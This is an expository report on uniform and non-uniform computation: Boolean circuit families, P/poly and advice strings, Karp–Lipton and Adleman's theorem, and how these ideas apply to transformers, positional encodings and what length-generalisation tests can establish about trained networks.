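# Uniform and non-uniform computation: what testing a trained network can establish about inputs of every length

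## Circuits, algorithms and trained networks

Uniform and non-uniform computation are two ways of answering a yes-or-no question about strings of symbols. Uniform computation uses one algorithm for strings of every length, while non-uniform computation may use a different device for each length, and even the devices for lengths 100 and 101 may be unrelated. The distinction comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires. It matters for trained neural networks because developers test a model on inputs up to some length, users then give it longer ones, and it is far from obvious what the tests establish about the longer inputs.

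When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model stays focused across millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in long-running tasks. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the model's context window, the most tokens it can take in at once, is one million. In longer tasks, something has to summarise or drop the earlier text. Agentpedia, a secondary source, reports Anthropic's test results for Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. On GraphWalks, a test in which a model traces connections through a large graph, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at one million, the longest version reported. Predicting performance at three million tokens from these two scores would be a guess, even if both had been perfect.

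Real prompts are too varied for theorems, so the theory works with something much plainer.

### Parity as a circuit and as a program

A string is a finite sequence of symbols from a fixed alphabet, here usually 0 and 1. A language is a set of strings, and it represents the question of whether a given string is in the set. For example, parity is the set of strings with an even number of 1s, which includes 0, 11 and 1010 but not 1 or 1011. In *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), Strobl, Merrill and colleagues define parity as the strings with an odd number of 1s, which swaps the yes and no answers but makes no difference here. Parity is a good test case because flipping any single bit reverses the answer, so a device that ignores even one position in strings of a given length gets half of those strings wrong.

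A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. Wires run forwards from the input bits to one output gate, never in a loop, and the value at the output gate is the answer. With ∧ for AND, ∨ for OR and ¬ for NOT, here is a circuit for parity on three bits:

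$$a = (x_1 \lor x_2) \land \lnot (x_1 \land x_2)$$

$$b = (a \lor x_3) \land \lnot (a \land x_3)$$

$$\text{answer} = \lnot b$$

The value *a* is 1 when exactly one of the first two bits is 1, and *b* is 1 when the number of 1s among all three bits is odd. On the string 101, *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and the answer is 1, meaning yes. The whole circuit has nine gates.

The three-input circuit cannot take a fourth bit. Every circuit has a fixed input length, so recognizing a language with strings of many lengths takes a circuit family, which is a sequence of circuits $C_1, C_2, C_3, \dots$ with one for each input length. To classify a string of length *n*, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, one picks out $C_n$ and runs the string through it. For parity, each extra bit adds a block of four gates, so $C_n$ has $4n-3$ gates, or 397 for a hundred bits.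 This growth is polynomial, meaning no faster than some fixed power of *n*, which complexity theorists use as a rough boundary of what is feasible. A circuit could instead check the input against a list of every string with an even number of 1s, but that list grows from four entries for three bits to $2^{99}$, more than $6 \times 10^{29}$, for a hundred bits.

The parity circuits are all built by the same method, but the circuits in a family need not be. For example, a sequence that computes parity on inputs up to length 1,000 and answers yes to every longer input is also a circuit family, though it decides a different language. Complexity theorists call a family uniform when one algorithm, given *n*, outputs $C_n$ within a stated resource limit, and non-uniform when they impose no such condition.

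The standard mathematical model of an algorithm is the Turing machine: a finite table of rules controlling a head that moves along an unbounded tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. A longer input occupies more tape, but the table stays the same. Parity needs only two states, "even" and "odd", and no writing at all. The machine starts in "even". When it reads a 1 it switches state, when it reads a 0 it stays put, and when the string ends it answers yes if the state is "even". On 101 it goes from even to odd, stays at odd, and returns to even. (A machine that reads its input once and has only a fixed set of states for memory is a finite automaton.)

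The three-bit circuit carries out the steps of this program, with one block of four gates for each step. The values *a* and *b* hold the state after the second and third bits, with 1 meaning odd. Any program can be turned into a family of circuits in this way, but the reverse may not be possible, because the circuits for different lengths may share no rule that a program could follow.

### What a transformer computes

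A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights using examples, and afterwards they stay fixed. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a kind of network that resembles both a circuit and a program.

The input arrives as a sequence of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and adds a positional encoding, the numbers that mark where in the input the token stands:

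$$x_i = \mathrm{WE}(w_i) + \mathrm{PE}(i)$$

The vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers. The distinctive part of each layer is attention, which moves information between positions. In the definition that Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) give in *The Transformer Cookbook*, the layer multiplies every vector by three matrices of weights to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The match between the query at position *i* and the key at position *j* gives a score $s_{i,j}$. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and position *i* receives the average of all the values in those shares:

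$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{s_{i,k}}}, \qquad c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j$$

A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and the next layer begins. To get a yes-or-no answer, theorists usually reduce the final vector at the last position to a single number and read a positive number as yes. A language model instead converts that vector into a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

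Like a program, a transformer applies the same weights at every position, however long the input. But its number of layers does not grow with the input, so it looks more like a shallow circuit. The parity circuit above, by contrast, gets deeper with every bit. Strobl and colleagues note that parity is a classic example of a language that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot decide. Softmax attention can avoid this limit because averaging over all positions is a form of counting. Generating text also helps, because a model that writes "odd" or "even" after each bit can follow the two-state program directly. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with such intermediate tokens are strictly more powerful than those without.

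Precision, the number of bits that store each number inside the network, is one of two features of real systems that complicate claims about "every length". If attention weights *n* tokens equally, each weight is $1/n$, which a fixed number of bits rounds to zero once *n* is large enough. Theorists therefore often let the precision grow in proportion to $\log n$, but the result no longer describes a single piece of hardware running at a fixed precision.

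The other is the context window. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that, in theory, input length is no more a parameter of a transformer than of a finite automaton. Deployed models, however, have a hard limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, at most 922,000 of them input. Strobl and colleagues give two reasons to study all lengths despite this limit. Fixing a maximum makes every language finite and erases the distinctions the theory is about, and the maximum keeps rising (their example, GPT-4 Turbo, had 128,000 tokens). The second reason seems better for practical purposes. Even with a limit of a million tokens, nobody can test every input that fits in the window, because there are more bit strings of length 300 than atoms in the observable universe. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

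Researchers call correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training length generalisation.

### Whether a network exists, whether training finds it, whether tests can tell

Claims that a transformer "can do" parity tend to conflate three possibilities: that some choice of weights computes parity, that training finds such weights, and that someone can know that it has.

Whether a transformer can recognise parity is a matter for proof, and the answer depends on the details of the architecture. In *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) proved that a transformer of any size cannot recognise parity, even at very small lengths, if it has no positional encodings and each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. On a string of 1s, every token starts as the same vector, and attention only averages identical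 vectors, which gives the same result however many there are. The output after two 1s therefore equals the output after three, so one of the two answers must be wrong. This is a little surprising, since parity does not depend on the order of the bits.

With positional encodings, a transformer can recognise parity at every length. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs one whose weights are the same for all lengths. Its positional encoding, however, depends on the length of the string, because it includes the fraction $i/n$, where $i$ is the token's position and $n$ is the length. The token at position 5 carries 0.5 in a string of length 10 and 0.05 in a string of length 100. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) removes that dependence but uses three layers instead of two.

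Their construction works roughly as follows. Write Σ for the number of 1s in the input, and suppose there is at least one. The first two layers compute a number $a_i$ for each position *i*, arranged so that the largest of them falls at position Σ and nowhere else. The positional encoding also supplies $(-1)^i$, which is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. The third layer multiplies each $a_i$ by a large factor $f(n)$, so that softmax gives almost the whole share to position Σ, and then averages the signs:

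$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{a_i f(n)} (-1)^i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{a_i f(n)}} \approx (-1)^{\Sigma}$$

The result is positive when Σ is even and negative when it is odd. A separate small calculation handles strings with no 1s.

This needs the factor $f(n)$, although nothing in the network receives *n* as an input. The construction uses the encodings $p(1) = f(1)$ and $p(i) = i f(i) - (i-1) f(i-1)$. The first *n* encodings sum to $n f(n)$ because the other terms cancel, so their average over the input is $f(n)$. This works for any function *f*, including functions that no program can calculate. "Completely uniform" in the title therefore means that the encoding does not change with the length of the input, which is weaker than saying that an algorithm generates it. Parity does not need such a function; the bounds in the proof imply that growth on the order of $n^2 \log n$ is enough. The encodings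 still grow without limit, so hardware with a fixed precision cannot store them for every length.

Kozachinskiy and Steifer chose the weights in that proof by hand. A learning procedure that starts from random weights and sees only examples may not find weights that work, and in older experiments it usually did not. Strobl and colleagues cite Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal's finding that transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 bits, and later tests by Delétang and colleagues in which transformers learned majority (whether more than half the bits are 1s) but not parity. Kozachinskiy and Steifer partly explain these failures with Michael Hahn's theorem that a transformer recognising parity must do so with low confidence. These results concern networks trained on the task itself, and they are weak evidence about a present-day language model that can write out a running tally.

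Suppose a trained network gives the right answer on every bit string of up to 50 bits, more than two quadrillion of them. Its weights might implement the two-state program, but the results would be the same if they implemented something that agrees with parity up to length 50 and departs from it at 51, like the circuit family that switches to answering yes. An impossibility proof can sometimes rule out the first possibility without running the network. For example, a transformer of the kind without positional encodings will fail on some string of 1s. A proof that a suitable network exists, however, doesn't show that the trained network is one. This problem also affects the question about training, since an experimenter who reports that a network has learned parity has normally tested it on strings of certain lengths and inferred the rest.

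## Advice strings and non-uniform circuit families

A short program can print any circuit in the family that computes parity up to length 1,000 and answers yes to every longer input. For some other families, no program can do this. To study them, complexity theorists often use one algorithm for every length and put whatever varies with length into an advice string, an extra input that may depend only on the length of the main input. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, credit the resulting class of languages, P/poly, to Karp and Lipton's *Turing machines that take advice* (1982).

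### Two definitions of P/poly

P/poly is the class of languages that circuit families of polynomial size can decide. A language *L* is in P/poly if there are a constant *c* and circuits $C_1, C_2, \dots$ such that each $C_n$ has at most $n^c + c$ gates and correctly decides whether each string of length *n* is in *L*.

The other definition uses a single Turing machine *M*, which runs in polynomial time, and a sequence of advice strings $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$ of polynomial length. For every string *x* of length *n*, it requires that

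$$M(x, \alpha_n) = 1 \iff x \in L$$

The P in the name refers to the machine's running time and "poly" to the length of the advice. All $2^n$ strings of length *n* share the same $\alpha_n$. The definition requires only that suitable advice exist, whether or not anyone could find it.

To turn circuits into advice, let $\alpha_n$ be a description of $C_n$ that lists each gate's type and inputs. The machine reads the description and evaluates the gates in order. The description's length is not much greater than the circuit's size. For example, the parity circuit for a hundred bits consists of 99 blocks of four gates and a final NOT gate, or 397 gates. With the 100 input bits, that makes 497 items, so nine bits are enough to name each one. Describing a gate takes two such names plus two bits for its type, or 20 bits, so the whole description is 7,940 bits long.

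The conversion from advice to circuits starts with a machine *M* that runs for at most *T* steps on an input of length *n* with its advice, where *T* is polynomial in *n*. The run can be written as a grid in which each row records the whole tape, the position of the head and the machine's state after one more step. The head moves one cell at a time, so the content of a cell depends only on that cell and its two neighbours in the row above, and a block of gates whose size depends on *M* but not on *n* can compute it. On the order of $T^2$ copies of the block fill the grid, and a few more gates check whether the machine ended by answering yes. Bun (2023), in *Circuits, Non-Uniform Computation*, sketches this construction, while Arora and Barak first regularise the head's movements, which reduces the number of gates to about $T \log T$.

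The circuit now has inputs for both *x* and the advice. Every string of length *n* comes with the same advice, so we can fix the advice inputs to the bits of $\alpha_n$. This leaves a polynomial-size circuit for *x* alone, which completes the proof. With empty advice, the same construction shows that P/poly contains P, the class of languages that ordinary polynomial-time algorithms decide.

### How much work the circuit-builder may do

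A program can easily print a grid of identical blocks, so ordinary algorithms give uniform circuit families. Uniformity conditions differ in the computational resources they allow the printing program.

A family is P-uniform if a Turing machine, given *n* as a string of *n* ones, outputs $C_n$ in time polynomial in *n*. Given an input *x* of length *n*, an algorithm can then print $C_n$ and run it on *x*, both in polynomial time. P-uniform families therefore decide exactly the languages in P and have none of the extra power of P/poly.

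Log-space uniformity also limits the builder's working memory to a constant times $\log n$ bits. For an input of a million bits, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, so the builder can store a few counters and pointers but not the whole circuit, which it outputs one gate at a time. Polynomial-size families that meet this condition still decide exactly the languages in P, because filling in the grid needs little more than counting rows and columns.

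Both conditions give P, but Barrington, Immerman and Straubing argue for the stricter one in *On Uniformity Within NC¹* because a powerful builder can do the circuits' computing for them. Suppose the question is whether *n* itself has some property that takes polynomial time to check. A polynomial-time builder can work out the answer and print a trivial circuit that always outputs it. The circuits then seem very capable, although the builder did all the computing. To study very shallow circuits, such as those of constant depth, theorists therefore need a builder weaker than the circuits.

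Barrington and colleagues use DLOGTIME uniformity for this (the D is for deterministic). The builder now answers questions of the form "does gate *a* have type *t*, and does *b* feed it?" in time proportional to $\log n$, instead of printing anything. It cannot read a whole input of length *n* in that time, so they let it write down an address and jump straight to the symbol there. It can also find *n* by binary search and add and subtract short numbers.

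The parity circuits meet this condition. We can label the four gates in the block for bit *k* with *k* in binary followed by 00, 01, 10 or 11. The last two digits give a gate's type, and the rest identify the input bit and the earlier block that feed it. Checking a claimed wire means comparing two short numbers and perhaps subtracting 1. Barrington and colleagues also proved that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits meeting this condition recognize exactly the languages that first-order logic can define, using phrases such as "for every position" and "there is a position", along with basic facts about the positions' numbers. The agreement between two such different definitions is some evidence that the condition isn't an accident of how one sets up the machine.

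### An undecidable language with two-gate circuits

Because P/poly has no uniformity condition, it contains languages that no algorithm can decide, even in unlimited time. The standard example comes from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves this problem in every case.

Let *H* be the set of all strings whose length *n*, written in binary, encodes a program and an input on which that program stops. (Arora and Barak use a version that contains only strings of 1s, but the argument is the same.) *H* is undecidable, because an algorithm for it would solve the halting problem. One could encode any program and input as a number *n*, write down *n* ones and run the algorithm on that string. The string would be extremely long, but undecidability does not depend on running time.

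Yet *H* has tiny circuits. Membership depends only on the length, so all strings of length *n* get the same answer, and $C_n$ can be one of two circuits:

$$x_1 \lor \lnot x_1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_1 \land \lnot x_1$$

The first circuit always outputs 1 and the second always outputs 0. Each has two gates. For every *n*, one of them is correct, because the program either stops or it doesn't, so a correct family exists. But there is no general method for telling which circuit to use. One bit of advice for each length is enough, and the machine copies it to the output.

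*A Note on the Non-Uniform Model of Computation*, a handout for an MIT cryptography course, points to another argument for this. Programs are finite texts, so they can all be put in a numbered list. Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that the infinite sequences of bits cannot. Hence there are ways of choosing one advice bit for each input length that no program computes, and in fact most are of this kind.

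"One bit of advice" means one bit for each input length *n*. The bit can change with *n*, so the whole sequence contains infinitely many bits, and a programmer cannot always include it in the program. If the machine instead received the same string at every length, whether one bit or a trillion, a programmer could copy that string into the program and do without advice. A constant string therefore adds nothing to P. The same is true of advice that differs at only finitely many lengths, since a program can store a finite list of exceptions, and of advice that a polynomial-time program can compute from *n*. For a trained network, then, we need to find out whether anything in the system changes with the length of the input, and by what rule.

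### Why advice cannot hold every answer

Advice can settle an undecidable question, but it is too short to settle every question by listing the answers. A full table for inputs of length 20 needs one bit for each of the $2^{20}$ strings, or 1,048,576 bits, while advice of $n^2$ bits has 400. One bit per length is enough for *H* because all inputs of the same length have the same answer.

A larger polynomial only raises the length at which the table stops fitting. Advice of $n^5$ bits can hold the whole table at length 20, with more than two million bits to spare, but from length 23 onwards the table is longer than the advice. For any finite range of lengths, however, some polynomial is large enough to hold every table, so membership in P/poly restricts a language only asymptotically.

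The shortage of room also leads to a proof that most languages are outside P/poly. There are $2^{2^n}$ functions from *n*-bit strings to yes or no, because each of the $2^n$ strings can independently get either answer. A fixed machine with *a* bits of advice can compute at most $2^a$ of them, one for each possible advice string. At length 20 with 400 bits, it computes at most this share of all functions:

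$$\frac{2^{400}}{2^{1{,}048{,}576}} = 2^{-1{,}048{,}176}$$

P/poly allows any machine and any polynomial, so the argument needs one more step. A random language can be chosen by tossing a coin for every string. For a fixed machine and a limit of $n^c + c$ advice bits, the probability that suitable advice exists at length *n* is at most $2^{n^c + c - 2^n}$. This goes to zero as *n* grows, so the probability that suitable advice exists at every length is zero. There are only countably many pairs of a machine and a constant *c*, so the probability that any pair works is also zero. A random language is therefore outside P/poly with probability 1.

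Arora and Barak bound the number of circuits with at most *S* gates by $2^{9S\log S}$. With $S = 2^n/(10n)$, this is less than $2^{0.9 \cdot 2^n}$, a vanishing fraction of the $2^{2^n}$ Boolean functions on *n* bits. At length 20, nearly every function needs more than 5,242 gates. *Circuit Size versus Uniform Complexity* (Beame, 2008) gives a sharper form of Claude Shannon's theorem, by which a typical function needs about $2^n/n$ gates. According to *Karp-Lipton, Circuit Lower Bounds, Restricted Circuit Classes* (Bun, 2023), no function needs much more than that, so a typical function is about as hard as the hardest. These results do not identify a particular hard function.

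### Replacing coin tosses with advice

Randomised algorithms give a more ordinary example of what advice can do than *H*, which is an artificial language.

BPP is the class of languages that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide using random bits, with an error probability of at most 1/3 on each input. Leonard Adleman's theorem, to which Charles Bennett and John Gill also contributed, states that BPP is contained in P/poly. In the proof, the advice for each input length is a single set of random bits that works for every input of that length.

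Running the algorithm *m* times on the same input, with fresh random bits each time, and taking the majority answer makes it more reliable. The majority can be wrong only if at least half the runs fail, whereas on average at most a third do. A Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for sums of independent trials, limits the probability of this to $e^{-m/18}$. With $m = 18n$ runs, the probability of a wrong majority on any particular input is at most $e^{-n}$.

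The advice must work for all $2^n$ inputs at once. This is where the union bound comes in: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. If *R* is the complete set of random bits for all the runs, then

$$\Pr_R[\text{the majority is wrong on some input of length } n] \le 2^n \cdot e^{-n} = \left(\frac{2}{e}\right)^n < 1$$

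This probability is less than 1, so at least one choice of *R* works for every input of length *n*. Let $\alpha_n$ be one such choice. It is 18*n* times as long as the random bits for one run, so its length is polynomial in *n*, and the algorithm can use it in place of random bits.

At length 20 there are 360 runs. The majority is wrong on a given input with probability at most about two in a billion, so the probability that it is wrong on at least one of the 1,048,576 inputs is at most about 0.2 per cent. A random *R* therefore works for every input at least 99.7 per cent of the time. If each run uses 20 random bits, *R* has 7,200 bits, compared with about a million in the full table.

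Testing for prime numbers follows the same pattern. The Miller–Rabin test does a calculation with a randomly chosen number called a base, and for any odd composite number, at least three quarters of the bases reveal that it is composite. For numbers of up to 32 bits, the bases 2, 7 and 61 together reveal every composite, so they can replace the random choice and serve as the advice for length 32.

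Unlike the advice for *H*, this advice is computable. A slow but ordinary program could find $\alpha_n$ by trying every candidate on every input of length $n$, so the advice saves only time. It may not save much, since complexity theorists generally believe that BPP equals P, in which case a fast algorithm would need neither randomness nor advice.

### If advice could solve satisfiability

A more important question is whether short advice would help with the hard problems people want to solve. Many of these are in NP, the class of languages in which every yes answer has a short certificate that a polynomial-time machine can check. The usual example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula built from ANDs, ORs and NOTs can be set to make the formula true. Any setting that makes it true is a certificate.

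Advice resembles a certificate, but Bun points out that a certificate can be different for every input, while all inputs of a given length must share the same advice. However, advice helps with no answers as much as with yes answers, and the machine doesn't need to check it, because the definition assumes that the advice is right.

In the early 1980s Karp and Lipton considered the possibility that P and NP differ and yet, for each size of formula, some short and fast program solves SAT. They showed that this would have an unlikely consequence. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes that extends NP. An NP question has the form "is there a *v* that passes this check?", the next level includes questions of the form "for every *u*, is there a *v*?", and each further level adds another alternation between "for every" and "there is". Most complexity theorists expect every level to contain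 something new. The Karp–Lipton theorem states that if NP is contained in P/poly, the whole hierarchy collapses to its second level. (Their original version had a collapse to the third level, and Arora and Barak report that Karp and Lipton credited the stronger one to Michael Sipser.)

The proof turns a "for every, there is" question into a "there is, for every" question. Take the statement that for every *u* there is a *v* making the formula $\varphi(u,v)$ true. If SAT has polynomial-size circuits, then it also has polynomial-size circuits that output a satisfying setting whenever there is one. To build such a circuit, fix the first variable to 0, ask the SAT circuit whether the rest can still work, change the variable to 1 if not, and continue with the next variable. Writing $C(u)$ for the setting that a circuit *C* proposes when the first group of variables is *u*, the original statement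 is equivalent to

$$\exists C \; \forall u : \; \varphi(u, C(u)) = 1$$

If the original statement is true, the assumed circuit works as *C* and passes for every *u*. If it is false, some *u* has no suitable *v*, so every circuit fails on that *u*. Nobody has to know how to find *C*, or to trust it, because substituting its output for *v* in the formula exposes a bad answer. The two kinds of second-level question therefore have the same power, and all the higher levels collapse to the second.

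The theorem is conditional, so it does not prove that SAT lies outside P/poly, but it is a good reason to think so. If SAT does lie outside, then P/poly contains the undecidable language *H* but not SAT, which any computer can decide by trying every setting of the variables. This is possible because deciding *H* requires only one answer at each length. SAT requires an answer for every formula, and the advice would have to compress all those answers into a short string that a fast machine could use.

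### What an unbuildable model is good for

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, object that a non-uniform family has an infinite description, and they call such families a "physically unrealizable model of computation". They are concerned with what transformers can compute, and a result placing a kind of network within a non-uniform class is hard to interpret when that class contains undecidable languages, even if its circuits are very shallow. The objection seems right about P/poly as a description of devices. Someone can build $C_{100}$, or every circuit up to $C_{1000}$, but building the whole family for *H* would take infinitely many facts that no procedure supplies.

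Non-uniformity has a practical meaning in cryptography, where an attacker may do a great deal of work in advance. The MIT handout gives the example of Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method by which two parties agree on a secret key over an open line. Where many users relied on the same fixed prime, an attacker could carry out one long computation for that prime and then break individual exchanges quickly. The result of that computation serves as the advice. A proof that a system is secure against every non-uniform attacker covers such attacks, but it must also cover some attackers who could never exist.

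Complexity theorists use non-uniform circuits mainly to prove lower bounds, and the circuits' extra power makes those bounds stronger. If no polynomial-size family decides a language, even with arbitrary advice at every length, then no polynomial-time algorithm decides it either. In particular, a proof that SAT lies outside P/poly would show that P ≠ NP. Bun suggests that such a proof may be easier to find than a direct one about Turing machines, as do Arora and Barak, since a circuit is a finite object whose parts one can examine.

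Progress on this strategy was slow at first. Arora and Barak's 2007 draft reported that the best known lower bound for any language in NP was roughly 5*n* gates, which is far from ruling out polynomial size. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that an OpenAI model has since proved a bound of *n* times a power of $\log n$ for deciding whether all the items in a list are different. Earlier bounds for problems of this kind were linear. The advance is larger for algebraic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that such circuits need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a function related to the determinant of a matrix. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this as a problem that researchers had long regarded as a warm-up for P versus NP. No one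 has yet proved the corresponding bound for Boolean circuits and SAT.

The theorem that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute parity holds for non-uniform families, so it also covers any network that such circuits can simulate, however its weights were chosen. The excess power of non-uniform families makes positive results weaker. A proof that some non-uniform family computes a language is much less informative about machines, because the family may be impossible to construct.

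## Do a network's weights act as an advice string?

A trained network's weights resemble an advice string. They are a long list of bits, they take far more work to produce than to use, and they don't depend on the particular input. But an advice string may change with the length of the input, while a developer normally releases one set of weights for inputs of every length. Whether the comparison works depends on what we mean by "the network".

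If the network has a maximum input length of *N* tokens, we can treat it as a single circuit. We pad shorter inputs with blanks, and gates can carry out the network's fixed arrangement of arithmetic. This is true of anything that runs on real hardware, so it isn't very informative. "Uniform" and "non-uniform" describe infinite families of circuits, so neither term applies to a single circuit.

Alternatively, we can ignore the maximum input length and consider what the same weights would compute at every length. The weights are then constants in a program. The circuit for length 1,000 has the same parts as the circuit for length 100, repeated more times, and one algorithm can print both. On this reading, the network is a uniform family of circuits.

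"The network" can also mean a series of models, each larger than the last, trained from scratch and able to take longer inputs. The weights of one model need not be related to those of the next, so the series resembles a non-uniform family. In this report, a scaling family is a series of models whose window, precision or size grows with the length of the input.

### Fortnow's case for the series of models

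In an October 2025 blog post, *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow argues for comparing the series to a non-uniform family. He recalls that complexity theorists used to see non-uniformity as a technicality that rarely helped in practice, and says that AI has changed his mind. The weights, which training fixes in advance, serve as the non-uniform part, and they change whenever a developer trains a larger model.

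Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, gives three reasons for treating weights as advice. First, training takes months, while using the trained model takes seconds or minutes. Second, the weights are a lossy compression of hundreds of trillions of tokens of training data. Third, a retrained model computes differently from its predecessor and gets better results. Fortnow also points out that a leading model has about a trillion weights and a context window of about a million tokens, so the number of weights is roughly the square of the input length, much like polynomial advice.

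*Provable learning separation for predicting time-evolution of quantum many-body systems* (2026) independently uses advice classes to analyse machine learning for the same reason: they describe preparation that takes a lot of computation followed by use that takes little.

One commenter on Fortnow's post objected that training is itself an algorithm. Given *n*, a single program could set up a transformer of size polynomial in *n*, run gradient descent (which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on examples) and output the result. That would make the whole series uniform. The commenter then answered their own objection by saying that training runs have grown from about $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations to $10^{26}$, which feels like far more work than extending a multiplication circuit to longer numbers.

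I don't think the answer succeeds, because training is still an algorithm that constructs the networks, however much computation it takes. If training takes time polynomial in *n*, the family is P-uniform and decides only languages in P. Fortnow himself says it would be a stretch to call training time exponential, and he grants that the learning process is typically uniform. Because training takes so much computation, the family may fail a strict uniformity condition, such as the log-space one, but it doesn't follow that the family fails all of them.

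The training data are a better reason to treat the weights as advice. Much of what a language model learns is a record of what people happened to write, which no program could compute from the number *n*. For a task like parity, though, a program can also generate the training examples, so the whole process from *n* to finished weights is an algorithm.

The two series are also indexed differently. A circuit family is indexed by input length, so $C_{100}$ handles only inputs of length 100. GPT-3 and GPT-4 both accept a 100-token prompt, and nobody chooses between them by counting tokens. Another commenter made the related point that training seems to produce "a large finite blob of valuable information", with nothing in it specific to the size of the problem. This seems right about any one model. Its weights are then the same advice string for every input length, which adds nothing to P.

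So Fortnow's comparison reasonably describes how AI improves over the years, but it has little bearing on testing. Someone who tests a model wants to know how that model, with the same weights, will behave on longer inputs, not how its successor will.

### How length-dependent information gets in

Even with one set of weights, other parts of a transformer can supply information that depends on length. The most familiar is a table of learned position vectors, in which training sets a separate vector of *d* numbers for each position up to a maximum. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) analyse such a design in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Raising the maximum adds parameters. If *d* = 1,000 and each number has 16 bits, each new position adds 16,000 bits, which is more than the one bit of advice per length that the undecidable language *H* from the previous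 section needs.

Training adjusts the vector for position 5,000 only when an example has at least 5,000 tokens. Li and colleagues note that a model that learns a separate vector for each position cannot learn vectors for positions that never occur in training. Its behaviour at those positions may depend on the vectors' initial values, so good results up to position 4,999 are a poor guide to its behaviour at later positions.

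Other designs calculate the positional encoding from a formula, which extends to any position. But theorists often allow the formula to be any function at all, and this can let in as much information as a table. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, give a very simple example. Let $f(i)$ be 1 if strings of length *i* are in the language and 0 if they are not, and give position *i* the encoding $(i, f(i))$. The network needs one attention layer. At the last position the query is a constant γ, and position *j* has the key *j* and the value $f(j)$, so that

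$$s_{n,j} = \gamma j, \qquad c_n = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{n,j}\, f(j)$$

The score falls by γ with each step to the left. With γ = 2, the last position gets at least $1 - e^{-2}$, or about 86 per cent, of the attention. The result $c_n$ is therefore at least 0.86 when $f(n)$ is 1 and at most 0.14 when $f(n)$ is 0, so comparing $c_n$ with one half gives the right answer.

This network is "completely uniform" in the same sense as the parity transformer of Kozachinskiy and Steifer. Yet if *f* is the list of answers for *H*, the network decides an undecidable language, because it gets the answers from *f*, which no program can compute.

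Position encodings can also hold a whole circuit. Li and colleagues choose a new set of encodings for each input length and let the transformer write intermediate tokens. Each position's encoding describes one gate: its type and the two earlier values that feed it. The transformer fetches those values by attention, applies the gate and writes the result as the next token. For the hundred-bit parity circuit, it would write 397 tokens, one for each gate. With polynomially many tokens, these transformers decide exactly the languages in P/poly, even if every number inside them has a constant number of bits. If a Turing machine must generate the parameters efficiently from *n*, the class shrinks to P.

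Advice can also enter, less obviously, through the precision of the weights. A number such as 1/3 has infinitely many binary digits, and a computer stores only the first few. If the number of stored digits grows with the input, the network processes longer inputs using digits that were not available for shorter ones. The extra digits of 1/3 add no advice, because a short program can calculate them. But if a weight's digits follow no rule, each increase in precision adds new advice.

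The prompt can also carry advice. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that takes a circuit description and an input, and evaluates the circuit on that input. Someone who supplied the right description for each input length could make it decide undecidable languages. But an instruction that stays the same for every input is another constant string.

### When a transformer is uniform

Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that a transformer is uniform if its parts are easy enough to compute. Their result uses threshold circuits, whose gates can check whether at least *k* (or at most *k*) of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of languages that such circuits decide with constant depth and polynomial size. If every number inside a transformer has at most a constant times $\log n$ bits, and a machine with a similar amount of memory can compute each basic operation, the transformer's language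 is in log-space-uniform TC⁰.

The proof replaces each operation with a table. If the input has a million tokens, an operation on 20 bits has $2^{20}$ possible inputs, about as many as there are tokens. In general the table has polynomially many rows, so a circuit of polynomial size and depth 3 can look up the answer. This is enough for a non-uniform result, because the right table exists even if no program can fill it in. The uniform result also requires a machine that prints the circuit. The machine counts through the rows, computes each entry and prints the matching gates, which is why the operations must be computable in so little memory. This condition also applies to the positional encoding, so it excludes the one for *H*.

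*Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (Strobl, 2023) makes the same improvement, from a non-uniform bound to a uniform one, for a simplified kind of attention that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions.

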